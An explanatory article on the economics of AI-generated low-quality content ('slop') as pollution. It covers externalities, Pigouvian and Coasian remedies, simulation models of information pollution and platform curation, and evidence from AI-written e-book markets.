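# Pricing the pollution caused by AI-generated content

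## What does it mean to call AI-generated content a form of pollution?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio and video for almost nothing per item. Much of the work of dealing with this content falls on people who neither made it nor asked for it, such as readers who have to check it and editors who have to sort it. Economists call such a burden an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it and that the price does not reflect. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Since about 2024, lawyers, journalists and media scholars have described the worst AI-generated content in similar terms, and some want its producers to pay, much as governments charge firms for emissions.

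The website National Today is an example. In 2026, one directory of the site had more than 850,000 pages of local news in Google's index, all AI-generated, as the search consultant Glenn Gabe reported in GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*. *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished* (Bernstein, 2026) recounts an investigation by the technology news site Futurism. It found that the operation took articles from large newspapers and small local newsrooms, rewrote them without credit or a link, and published them under the names of invented reporters. Futurism's staff tried to count one day's stories and lost count at around 300. Google then removed the whole directory from its search results for "scaled content abuse", its term for publishing unoriginal pages in bulk.

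National Today paid for its model and hosting, but not for the reporting it rewrote. It also did not compensate the reader who wanted to know how a council vote went and had to work out whether to believe the page, or the people at Google who dealt with the site.

### Slop, spam and AI-generated content

AI-generated content is everything a generative model produces, from a competent translation to a page of nonsense. Slop is the low-quality part that people produce in bulk. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), the proceedings of a meeting of researchers, journalists and industry staff at Columbia University, treats slop as a subset of AI-generated content and reports that the term has no settled definition.

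Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defines it by low quality and, usually, large quantity. The law professors Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, quoted in Solove's *What's AI Slop?* (2026), instead ask whether the output took little exertion, whether it "asymmetrically burdens recipients", and whether it tends to degrade the field it enters. They could call a polished AI-written report slop if a colleague spent an hour on it before noticing that it had no substance. For an economist, the drawback of this test is that it makes "slop burdens others" true by definition, which leaves open how much AI-generated content qualifies.

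Deciding whether a text is slop is hard in practice. Weedon and colleagues describe work by Chantal Shaib and others at Northeastern University, who had professional editors annotate news articles and question-and-answer responses. The editors' verdicts were subjective but consistently reflected how useful, accurate and well written a text was. Existing automated tools could not reliably reproduce those verdicts, so slop does not yet have an equivalent of the meter that measures a factory's sulphur dioxide.

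Spam is unwanted bulk material, usually sent to sell something or to defraud. It is older than slop and doesn't require AI. In 2024, the Guardian's *Spam, junk … slop?* quoted the software developer Simon Willison comparing the two. He argued that before people had the word "spam", it was not clear to everyone that unwanted marketing messages were bad behaviour, and he hoped the word "slop" would make people see publishing unreviewed AI output the same way. National Today's AI-generated directory was both slop and spam, but an email scam typed by hand is only spam. The empty report on a colleague's desk is slop, but it isn't spam because nobody sent it in bulk. Google's own test is whether content is spam, and it told 404 Media, for *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*, that it does not focus on whether a human or an AI wrote an article.

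### Private cost, social cost and two classic remedies

Suppose a publisher pays $2.25 to generate a page. That figure is realistic, since Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify, a firm that monitors digital advertising, found a single group running more than 200 AI-written sites and estimated its cost at less than $2.25 per article page. The remaining numbers are invented. The page draws 1,000 views and earns $3 from advertisers, so the publisher gains 75 cents. Of the 1,000 visitors, 100 came for an answer, and each loses ten seconds before giving up. If their time is worth $18 an hour, each loses five cents and together they lose $5, while the other 900 neither gain nor lose.

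The private cost of the page is the $2.25 the publisher pays. Its social cost also includes the $5 of damage to others, for a total of $7.25. If the $3 from advertisers measures everything the page is worth to anybody, society loses $4.25 each time the publisher earns 75 cents, and the publisher has every reason to continue. This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. With 10 disappointed visitors instead of 100, the damage falls to 50 cents and the page does slightly more good than harm.

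The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed the first classic remedy in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). A Pigouvian tax is a tax per unit set equal to marginal external damage, the harm that one more unit does to others. Here the tax would be $5 a page, which raises the publisher's cost to $7.25. The publisher would stop making a page that earns $3, but would still make one that causes the same damage and is worth $10 to those who pay for it. The tax deliberately leaves some pollution in place, and it works only as well as the damage estimate it is based on.

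Ronald Coase attacked this framing in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), arguing that harm is reciprocal. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Stopping the machines would hurt the confectioner, just as running them hurt the doctor. Identifying who made the noise therefore does not settle the dispute, and one has to ask which loss is more serious.

Coase added that the two sides may settle the matter themselves if rights are clear and bargaining costs little. If the publisher has the right to publish, it stands to gain 75 cents from the page and the 100 visitors stand to lose $5 in total, so both sides are better off if the visitors pay the publisher an amount between those sums not to publish. If the visitors instead have a right to search results free of such pages, the publisher can offer them at most 75 cents to accept a $5 loss, and they refuse.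 The page goes unpublished in both cases, and who holds the right affects only whether the visitors have to pay the publisher.

Bargaining is difficult on the web. The 100 visitors don't know one another or know that they will land on the page, and each has only a nickel at stake. Paying publishers to withhold pages would also attract more people with pages to withhold. Coase recognized such obstacles, and where they are large, he wanted economists to compare the costs of every available arrangement, including doing nothing. For National Today, the least costly arrangement was probably the one that came about, since Google could remove 850,000 pages with a single decision.

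Large parties do form rough bargains. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) describes the open web as resting on one in which creators and publishers supplied content, and platforms gave acknowledgement and traffic in return. Macpherson and Tumadóttir think this bargain has broken down.

Some losses look like pollution but are not. If generated pictures push the price of a stock illustration from $50 to $40, an illustrator loses $10 on each sale and the buyer saves $10. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a loss that reaches others only through prices or lost business. In competitive markets it is not by itself a reason to intervene, because one side's loss is the other side's gain. A local newspaper suffers the same kind of loss when readers leave for a cheaper rival, whereas nobody gains when a reader wastes ten seconds. Copying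 the paper's articles is a separate wrong, which copyright law covers. News departs from the competitive case because a story costs a lot to report and almost nothing to show to one more reader. Lost advertising can therefore end reporting that people valued at more than it cost, and then the gains to others no longer offset the loss.

### Who bears the cost

AI-generated content harms readers mostly by making them spend time finding and checking information. This is also the least visible harm, since readers don't charge anyone for that time.

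Honest producers bear a mixture of purely pecuniary losses and losses that also harm their audiences. Weedon and colleagues recount that The French Whisperer, a long-running history channel on YouTube, reported a drop of roughly 60 percent in views over a year and blamed AI-made history videos. The channel's own explanation is weak evidence of cause. If viewers simply prefer the new videos, the channel's loss is pecuniary, but if they can no longer tell careful work from its imitation, they lose something too.

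Some victims are outside the market. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts within two months, none of whom exist. EFF now has to disown statements that its staff never made.

Hosts, moderators and editors have to sort generated content from human work. Neil Clarke, who edits the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, began receiving machine-written stories in late 2022. He could recognise them easily, but only by reading them, and within weeks he was on course to receive as many generated submissions as real ones. He closed submissions for a time in February 2023, which also shut out honest writers. Schools have a similar problem with students' work, and Solove (2026), in *AI’s Tax on Society*, counts the hours their staff spend on it among the costs that AI companies push onto everyone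 else.

Employers are hard to classify as victims of pollution. When one employee's empty AI-written memo wastes a colleague's morning, the harm falls on someone other than the writer but stays inside the firm, and a manager who notices can ban the practice without a tax. Advertisers whose banners appear on junk sites are also party to the transaction, and if the site deceived them, they are victims of fraud rather than pollution.

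AI-generated content may also harm developers of later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output lose the rarer parts of the original material. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite judged about half of the English-language articles in its early 2026 sample to be AI-generated. The AI industry therefore bears part of the damage it causes, but no company could protect its training data just by limiting its own output.

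### Where the analogy fits and where it fails

The comparison with plastic waste, one of several that Weedon and colleagues collect, rests on the idea that each piece is trivial but the total does harm. It also rests on the idea of a shared resource, which Macpherson and Tumadóttir call the knowledge commons, the stock of information that anyone can draw on. This commons deteriorates as people become less able to find the good part and those who made it become less willing to leave it in the open. Reading an article does not deplete the commons the way fishing depletes a fishery. Macpherson and Tumadóttir write that the more valuable the content, the more likely its owners are to hold it back.

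Pollution from many small sources is hard to police, but slop from news sites and podcasts is more like smoke from a few hundred chimneys. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French, most of them run by fewer than 300 operators (Jordaan, 2026, *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*). Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* traced at least 433 shows to one network. Three brothers bought up legitimate news sites, filled them with AI-written articles and claimed 50 million page views a month (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*). Within two weeks of that investigation, their company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*). Slop on social media comes from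 more scattered sources. Weedon and colleagues describe a teenager in Burkina Faso who made a fake video of a coup in France on his phone, drew 12 million views and earned €7.

The pollution analogy is weakest on the damage done by each unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. A generated page wastes no reader's time if nobody opens it, but may waste thousands of people's time if it appears at the top of a search result. Platforms decide where the page appears and earn advertising money from the traffic, whereas no one controls where the wind carries smoke.

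Readers also differ in what they want. Many people enjoyed Italian Brainrot, a series of absurd AI-made characters such as a ballerina with a cappuccino cup for a head, because it was ridiculous. Weedon and colleagues include junk food among their metaphors for slop, and that metaphor leads to a different policy than pollution does. Junk food chiefly harms the person who chose to eat it. If slop is like that, the case for intervention has to be that people choose poorly or that children need protection. The standard argument for a Pigouvian tax does not apply, because it depends on harm to others.

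AI-generated content also differs from a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide because it can be protected speech. Sarah Shirazyan, who contributed the passage on political dissent to the Columbia proceedings, points out that Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects expression through any medium. After Venezuela's disputed election of 2024, media organisations used AI news anchors to read out the work of human journalists, which helped shield the journalists from the government. A charge on all AI-generated content would apply to those anchors too, and limiting the charge to bad content would require an official to decide what is bad.

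### Who wants to put a price on it

In *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*, the technologist Mike Pepi sketched a levy on AI companies' market value to fund a public trust for culture. In spring 2026 he took the idea to the Guardian, where he called slop "something akin to a cognitive pollutant", as quoted in *Taxing the Slop* by RightsTech, a newsletter on media rights. His language fits a Pigouvian tax, which charges polluters for the harm they do to others, better than his levy does. A firm's bill would not rise when it generated one more page, and the harm that most concerns Pepi, the displacement of cultural workers, is largely pecuniary, meaning that it works through market prices. RightsTech came closer to Pigou with a levy that grows with the volume of output, which would also spare officials from judging quality.

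Others make similar demands for different reasons. Solove wants AI companies to internalise their costs, meaning to bear them themselves, so that the market can show which uses are worth having. The journalist Matt Pearce (2026) proposes a tax to fund reporting and research by people in *The idiot’s case for taxing AI to subsidize human journalists and scientists*. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a tax on tokens, the units of text in which developers count and bill model output, though the paper is about public revenue and corporate power as much as about damage. Hopke (2026), in *Stemming the Flood of Information Pollution*, argues for using the term "information pollution" more than for a tax. She argues that the term would draw attention to social and political harms as well as environmental ones.

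People object to the label for several reasons. Some participants in the Columbia meeting thought that "slop" condemns work that its makers and audiences value, and Weedon and colleagues warn that the word could become a partisan weapon, as the once descriptive term "fake news" did. The researcher Renée DiResta expects "made with AI" to become a poor guide to risk as synthetic material spreads, and would look instead at how people use the content. Companies that sell AI have their own reasons to object. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has urged the public to move past talk of slop and treat AI as a tool.

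Proposals to make producers pay, or to limit what they put out, draw on five instruments:

- A Pigouvian tax charges the producer, for each unit, the damage that the unit does to others.
- Liability lets people who suffer a loss claim compensation from the producer or the platform.
- Provenance rules require metadata, a watermark or a visible label that records who made a piece of content and how.
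- Tradable permits cap the total volume and let holders sell their share of it.
- An attention bond is a deposit that the sender posts and the recipient may keep if the message was not worth reading.

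## Why would cheap generation produce too much low-quality content?

All five instruments are based on the assumption that a market left alone produces too much low-quality content. Lower costs alone don't make this true. When better ovens make bread cheaper, people eat more of it, but that doesn't mean too much bread is produced. Output is excessive only when the social cost of one more unit exceeds its value, so a theory of slop has to explain who bears the extra cost and why the producer can ignore it.

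Part of the explanation predates generative AI. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2009) studies junk mail, telemarketing and spam, where senders compete for a recipient who has time for only some of the messages that arrive. Suppose a letter costs 10 cents to send and earns its sender $1 if opened. Mailing is profitable as long as the recipient opens more than one letter in ten, so senders keep adding letters until the rate falls to one in ten. If the cost drops to 1 cent, they continue until the rate reaches one in a hundred. A recipient who opens ten letters now receives 1,000 instead of 100 and is no better informed. Senders add these letters because each ignores the other senders' letters that its own crowds out.

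The mix of letters can also get worse. If the recipient opens letters at random, and the most profitable letters are the least worth reading, those letters drive out the others. Anderson and de Palma call this the Gresham's law of junk mail, after the rule that bad money drives out good. Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang have since built two models that apply similar reasoning to AI.

### How cheaper AI changes the mix

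*The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) divides content into two kinds. High-quality content is accurate and takes expertise to make. Low-quality content may be false or misleading, and producers can make it from templates. Both kinds require AI and skilled labour, but AI can replace labour more easily in low-quality content.

Economists measure how readily producers replace one input with another using the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Zhang and Zhang assume that it is above one for low-quality content (1.5 in their simulation) and below one for high-quality content (0.75). When the elasticity is above one, producers switch to cheaper AI so heavily that AI takes up a growing share of their costs. For example, the owner of a fake news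 site lays off the human rewriter. When it is below one, as for a newspaper that still needs its reporter however cheap AI becomes, human wages take up a growing share of costs instead.

When AI gets cheaper, producers save more on content for which AI makes up a larger share of the cost. At the simulation's starting values, a unit of labour costs eight times as much as a unit of AI, and AI accounts for 88 percent of the cost of low-quality content and 27 percent of the cost of high-quality content. Halving the price of AI would cut the cost of a low-quality item by 46 percent and that of a high-quality item by 16 percent. The gap in cost would widen, and producers who follow profit would move toward low-quality work.

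The elasticities don't guarantee that low-quality work always gains more when AI gets cheaper. If AI cost more than labour, it could take up a larger share of the budget for high-quality work, which would then gain more from a price cut. The paper proves only that AI's budget shares in the two kinds of work move apart as its price falls, which is enough for low-quality work to gain more once AI is cheap.

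Careful work may gain more than assumed. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe a team that used to spend five days on a five-minute animated science video. In autumn 2026 people began asking language models to write programs that draw such videos frame by frame, and the team now finishes three to five a day. That is at least a fifteenfold gain, even with a professional, Bo Zou, checking each video. Zou and Xu nevertheless expect the share of routine content to grow. They argue that anyone can now make a passable explainer, while better tools do not increase the number of people who have something to say. Their argument concerns who can enter the market, so it could hold even if the assumed elasticities are wrong.

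### Three failures

A shift toward low-quality content would not be a problem if the people who made and spread it also bore the harm it causes. Zhang and Zhang give three reasons why they don't. In their model, a single platform first decides how strictly to moderate and how much to promote each kind of content. Producers then choose what to make. Finally, readers see only an unreliable sign of quality and decide whether to make the effort to check the content.

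Producers ignore the harm their content does to misled readers and to public trust, an ordinary externality, because neither their share of the advertising revenue nor their own costs reflect it. In the model, public trust is a stock that pollution depletes.

Platforms amplify content that earns advertising revenue. That revenue rises with the amount of content they promote, whether good or bad, while moderation costs money and removes some of that content. In Zhang and Zhang's profit equation, the platform has no reason to moderate because advertisers pay the same for every promoted item and readers never leave. The second failure is therefore closer to an assumption than to a finding. In their simulation, however, the platform weighs revenue against users' trust.

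Readers as a group check content less than would be worthwhile, because each reader considers only their own benefit from checking. When someone looks up a quoted expert and finds that no such person exists, the signs of quality become a little more reliable for everyone, but only that reader spends the time. A flood of low-quality content makes the problem worse by making those signs less reliable.

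Zhang and Zhang derive a "paradox of AI progress" from these failures, in which cheaper AI lowers welfare, the total gain to everyone involved after costs. In their proof sketch, cheaper AI increases pollution, which lowers welfare. The sketch leaves out the direct benefit of cheaper production. If that benefit exceeds the harm from the added pollution, cheaper AI raises welfare and the paradox fails.

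### What the first simulation found

Zhang and Zhang simulated 100 producers, 300 readers and one platform under 20 combinations of AI price and elasticity. Pollution, measured as the low-quality share of the content that reaches readers, was 0.954 when AI cost 0.6 and 0.568 when AI cost 1.4. Welfare was only weakly correlated with the cost of AI, at 0.167, which would account for about 3 percent of the variation in welfare. These results support only the half of Zhang and Zhang's paradox about pollution, although they call the results strong validation of the paradox.

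They then compared five interventions with a baseline:

| Scenario | Welfare | Pollution | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.05 | 0.774 | 0.312 |
| "Tax" (larger revenue share for the platform) | 78.68 | 0.663 | 0.323 |
| Subsidy that makes checking cheaper | 79.29 | 0.612 | 0.236 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.753 | 0.272 |
| Technical intervention | 79.34 | 0.596 | 0.277 |
| Efficiency boost | 78.97 | 0.657 | 0.321 |

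The "tax" in the second row is a simulated increase in the platform's share of advertising revenue, which takes the same percentage from a careful article as from slop. The platform keeps the money, so it earns more from each item it promotes. This is not a Pigouvian tax, so the gain of 0.63 points is not evidence for or against one.

The joint policy has the highest welfare in the table, 2.3 percent above the baseline, and Zhang and Zhang take this as support for combining instruments. But the policy left pollution almost unchanged and trust lower than before, so the welfare gain can't have come mainly from reducing pollution. The differences between policies are also small compared with the variation between runs. An appendix lists welfare of 82.25 for the main run of the same simulation, without naming a policy, which is higher than under any intervention. The parameter table lists only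 one random seed, the number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so readers can't tell how much chance affected the results.

Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that they chose their parameters instead of estimating them from data. Outsiders would struggle to test other values because the paper's link to its code is an unfilled placeholder. The literature review is also unreliable, since it attributes an "attention tax" on online advertising to an article about hospital information technology. The model is useful for setting out a mechanism, but its welfare figures are too fragile to guide policy.

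### Why welfare can fall when costs fall

The second model, which Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, published in January 2026, puts the damage directly into each reader's gain from buying an item:

gain = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

Here q is the item's quality, θ is how much this reader cares about quality, and p is the price. D is the volume of AI-generated content on the market, β is how much the clutter hurts readers, and η is a scale factor. The last term stands for the time and effort of searching. Because of the logarithm, each addition to the clutter hurts less than the one before. With β at 2 and η at 1, the first unit of AI content imposes a penalty of 1.39 on every reader, including those who buy only human work, and the second adds 0.81.

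Cheaper production can then leave people worse off in total, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 readers each gain $3 from buying human-made articles, or $300 altogether. AI then makes articles so cheap that 200 people who used to buy nothing start buying AI-made ones, which are worth $1 more to them than the price. All 300 readers now have to search through more material. If the search costs each reader 50 cents, the old readers keep $250, the new ones gain $100, and the total rises to $350. If it costs 90 cents, the old readers keep $210, the new ones gain $20, and the total falls to $230. The new readers are still 10 cents each better off than before, so they keep buying, and AI sellers have no reason to stop.

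Zhang and Zhang argue more generally that, above some threshold value of β, cheaper AI reduces total welfare even though prices fall. Their proof attributes the loss to the readers who care most about quality leaving the market in frustration. That conflicts with their appendix, where clutter drives out the readers who care least about quality, as it must when everyone faces the same penalty. The loss in the example above doesn't depend on anyone leaving.

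In the model, AI makes each item for 5 percent of the human cost but cannot exceed 65 percent of human quality. A writer who could do slightly better by hand would face far higher costs for a slightly higher price, and so switches to AI or quits. The writers who still work by hand are clearly better than AI, which leaves nobody producing work just above AI's maximum quality. Zhang and Zhang call this gap a "middle-class hollow".

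In their baseline simulation, however, AI raises total welfare by 261 percent. The share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14.4 to 48.2 percent, and the price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00. This simulation sets β at 2.0, which they describe as high search friction. The decline in welfare appears only in other runs. In their plots, welfare climbs steadily with AI volume when β is 0.5, rises and then falls at intermediate values, and drops sharply from 2.5 upward. No data on readers' behaviour support any of these values.

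β is also hard to interpret without η, and the paper's parameter tables give no value for η in this role. At the baseline AI market share and a β of 2.0, the penalty is 0.61 if η is 1, which is more than half the price of an AI-made item. If η is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.07, or about 6 percent of the price.

Other figures are inconsistent. Zhang and Zhang report that the average price fell by 72.3 percent, but the prices and market shares in their table imply about 42 percent. They describe the AI price of 1.10 as close to the cost of production, which they set at 0.05. In the part of the simulation that follows creators over time, 18 percent of human creators survive, but this can't count as a prediction because they used a search algorithm to find settings in which some would.

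The ceiling on AI quality looks dated in December 2026. Zhang and Zhang meant it to describe late 2025, and their simulation over time lets AI's creative skill improve only slowly. The explainer videos that Zou and Xu describe became common within weeks of a new AI model's release in September 2026. A higher ceiling would make AI-made items more valuable to their buyers without increasing the penalty, because the formula counts every AI item as clutter at the same rate, whatever its quality. Better AI would therefore strengthen the case for cheap generation in Zhang and Zhang's model, although it would also push the hollow upward to more skilled creators.

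### Would a platform let its own feed fill up?

The harm from clutter also depends on how well someone sorts it. Zhang and Zhang associate a high β with poor curation. The main objection to both models is that companies curate most of the web, and they lose money when people stop reading. Unlike a mailbox, where nobody controls the competition for space, a feed has an owner with a reason to limit clutter.

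In Anderson and de Palma's model, such an owner, if it could charge senders, would cut the number of letters until recipients opened everything they received. If each letter has an even chance of being opened, a sender would pay twice as much for one that the recipient is sure to open, so the owner could deliver half as many letters, collect the same revenue and save on delivery. The owner would still ignore the annoyance that the remaining letters cause, because that annoyance doesn't reduce its income.

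A social media platform usually lets people post for free and sells viewers' time to advertisers. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, calculated the most profitable algorithm for such a platform. Good content makes viewers willing to sit through more advertisements, so the platform gives no exposure to creators below a minimum ability. Under some further conditions, it sets this minimum higher than would be best for viewers, because it can't turn all of their enjoyment into advertising revenue and so undervalues creators who are only just worth watching. This is the opposite of Zhang and Zhang's second failure, in which a platform shows too much poor content. Chen and colleagues do find that the platform shows people some items that aren't worth their time, but it does so to reward creators and encourage better work.

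This result depends on viewers being free to leave and on the platform being able to see quality. In practice, viewers are less likely to leave than the first condition suggests. A viewer who loses ten seconds to a bad video seldom closes an account over it, and someone whose friends or customers are all on one platform may put up with much more.

Audiences can also respond to a temporary drop in quality by becoming more selective. In *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026), this restores the reward for effort and brings quality back up. But quality stays low permanently if telling good content from bad takes too much work, and the paper warns that generative AI may increase that work.

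Platforms find it even harder to see quality. Chen and colleagues assume they can, because a platform can try out an item on randomly selected viewers. Zou and Xu point out that these trials take up viewers' time, which doesn't grow with the number of videos. In their toy model, 5 percent of new items are good, and each item goes to 100 trial viewers, then to 500 if it does well, then to 2,500. When the number of new items triples, the top group still consists almost entirely of good items. When it grows tenfold, each item gets a tenth of the trial views, chance decides more of the outcomes, and good items make up only about 12 percent of the top group. The platform could instead keep the number of trial viewers per item constant, but if trials originally took 10 percent of viewing time, they would take all of it at ten times the volume.

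These parameters are illustrative too. When Zou and Xu halved or doubled them one at a time, good items fell below half of the top group at a volume increase of between threefold and fortyfold. Platforms have published no figures on how far volume has risen. In the model, viewers also do all the sorting. A platform can screen items by machine first, and Zou and Xu accept that this would stop the plainly bad ones. But they doubt it would sort the much larger number of passable ones, which fits the finding that existing automated tools can't reliably reproduce editors' verdicts on slop.

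The problem gets worse if producers study the trials and add videos that just meet the platform's test. Good items then drop to about 7 percent of the top group when volume has only tripled. The platform may then promote slop even if it wants to remove it as much as its viewers do. The same difficulty limits a remedy in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025), which uses well-designed rewards and entry fees to prevent quality from collapsing. The remedy works only if the platform can measure quality, and the paper acknowledges that real assessments are noisy.

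Some platforms have reasons to want large amounts of AI-generated content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) lists the potential benefits to them, including a larger and more varied supply of content, more engagement and more advertising revenue. The conflict of interest is greater when a platform sells its own AI content. In the model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), such a platform earns more on its own content than on creators' work, and it sells as much of its own as it can without driving creators away. More generally, a platform's incentives depend on how it earns money. Teh (2022), in *Platform Governance*, found that marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay may encourage too much or too little competition among sellers, depending on the kind of fee they charge.

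A platform that wants to limit AI-generated content can pay creators for original work. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) simulates a platform whose creators can all use the same generator. Without such payments, everything on the platform appeared to be AI-generated, and as successive versions of the generator were trained on that material, they produced an ever narrower range of content. Payments on generous enough terms kept AI use down and preserved variety. That variety also benefits a platform that trains its generator on the content it hosts.

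Platforms have acted against bulk content, though often late and with blunt rules. Zou and Xu describe Demand Media, a company that paid freelancers $15 to $20 per piece and published more than 4,000 articles and videos a day. In 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote such low-quality sites, which affected about 11.8 percent of searches in the United States. In 2023 Amazon's self-publishing service limited each account to three new books a day. Google acted against National Today only after indexing hundreds of thousands of its AI-written pages.

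When a platform can't judge newcomers, it tends to protect accounts that already attract advertisers and make it harder for everyone else to get in. Zou and Xu expect this to keep more new creators from being noticed, a loss the platform can tolerate as long as its established creators stay. It has even less reason to count losses to people who don't use it. For instance, Google loses nothing when EFF's staff spend time disowning invented quotations.

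## Are buyers worse off when markets fill with AI-made works?

The models above describe how a flood of cheap content could hurt buyers, but their parameters are invented, so they can't show whether it has. Researchers have better evidence from records of what people bought, rated and bookmarked in markets for e-books, stock images and anime-style art. Buyers of e-books and stock images seem to have gained somewhat from the extra choice, while human creators lost business. The records don't show how long buyers had to search.

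### What readers gained from AI-written books

Amazon listed about 100,000 new e-books a month from 2020 to mid-2022 and more than 300,000 by late 2025. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost none of the books released before 2023 and about 53 percent of those from 2025. The number of flagged books rose roughly in step with total releases, so AI probably accounts for most of the extra titles.

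Most books containing AI-generated material find few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures, so they counted each book's ratings. Books with detected AI averaged about 6 ratings, and the rest about 82. This is partly because the human-written books had been on sale longer. When they compared books of the same category and month and adjusted for time on sale, those containing AI still had 61 percent fewer ratings.

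Lower average quality doesn't necessarily hurt readers, since they can skip the bad books. The quality of the books they might choose matters more. If a category's releases triple, its 500th-best book can be better than before even as the average gets worse. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern below the top 200 releases in each category and month, but no improvement within the top 200.

They then estimated the change in consumer surplus, which is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. For this they used a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products:

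surplus ∝ ln[1 + (Σ e^(δ/(1−σ)))^(1−σ)]

Here δ is a book's average appeal at its price, worked out from how many people read it, and the sum runs over all the new books on offer. σ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how easily one new book replaces another. If the AI-containing books disappeared, their readers would lose little when σ is near 1, because they would find another new book that suits them almost as well. They would lose more when σ is near 0, because other new books would be no better a replacement than a film or a walk.

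Using a σ of 0.443 from their earlier research, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI-containing books raised surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025. With other values of σ, the 2025 gain ranges from 3.2 to 9.8 percent. These results imply that AI-containing books made up more than half of the year's releases but drew only about 12 percent of the readership. The percentage gains are relative to the value of each year's new e-books, which are only a fraction of what people read.

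The estimate was once much higher. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote that AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, a summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research in May 2026, reported a gain of about 5 percent at the actual growth in releases and about 10 percent at the peak rate. Without that growth, the drop in average quality would have cut surplus by 13 percent. These calculations compared books from before and after the arrival of language models, without identifying which ones contained AI. The 7.2 percent estimate comes from a revision, also dated May, that used the detector to identify AI-containing releases and compared each year's releases with and without them.

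The abstract of the latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, says AI books raised surplus "only modestly" and gives no percentage. The May revision had already called its effects modest, so the estimate may not have fallen again. The new title replaces "quality" with "usage", which more accurately describes what a count of ratings measures.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation could never have shown a loss. Adding a book always raises surplus, however bad the book, because the formula treats readers as able to ignore it without any effort. It has no equivalent of the clutter penalty in Zhang and Zhang's second model. A little clutter might cancel the gain. Suppose a reader gets $50 of surplus a year from new e-books, an invented figure. A gain of 7.2 percent is then worth $3.60, or 12 minutes of her time at $18 an hour. If the extra titles add 12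 minutes a year to her searching, she is no better off.

The calculation also treats disappointed and satisfied readers alike, since a one-star rating adds as much to a book's usage as a five-star one. Books with AI-generated content average 4.22 stars, compared with 4.46 for books without it, though these averages reflect only readers who leave ratings.

### What happened to other authors' sales

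Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) used daily sales figures from a large publisher in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They sampled 14,419 e-books of genre fiction, such as romance, crime and fantasy, almost all self-published between January 2023 and March 2026. They left out titles that had practically never sold and ran the full text of each book through Pangram. The table shows how books with different amounts of AI text did from pre-order to 90 days after release.

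| Share of text flagged as AI | Titles | Sales | Revenue | Places in the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

Books with more than 25 percent AI text make up a smaller share of sales than of titles. The most successful one still brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies. These books' share of sales in the sample grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to roughly 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

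Books with AI text also took top sales positions in the sample. Each week, Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the sampled books in each genre by Amazon sales rank and kept the top 25. By the second quarter of 2026, books with any AI text held about 40 percent of these places, and books with substantial AI text made up 31 percent of the new arrivals. The sample leaves out every book published before 2023 and nearly everything from traditional publishers, so a book in this top 25 may be far down Amazon's own bestseller list.

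Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the newcomers diluted the market. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the catalogue in their sample grew 38-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures exaggerate the problem because the sample starts in January 2023, so its first quarter contains only books released in that quarter. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold by early 2026. Revenue would probably have grown less than that, because older books usually sell less than new ones.

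Their comparison of books at the same age is more convincing. Early revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text it was lower in seven, so the decline can't come only from weak AI books pulling down the average. The exception was the fantasy, supernatural and horror group, where AI text arrived last and was least common. Revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 percent there. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as evidence against a general slump, but one genre is weak evidence, and revenue per book had risen in 2024 before it fell. They describe their comparisons as associational.

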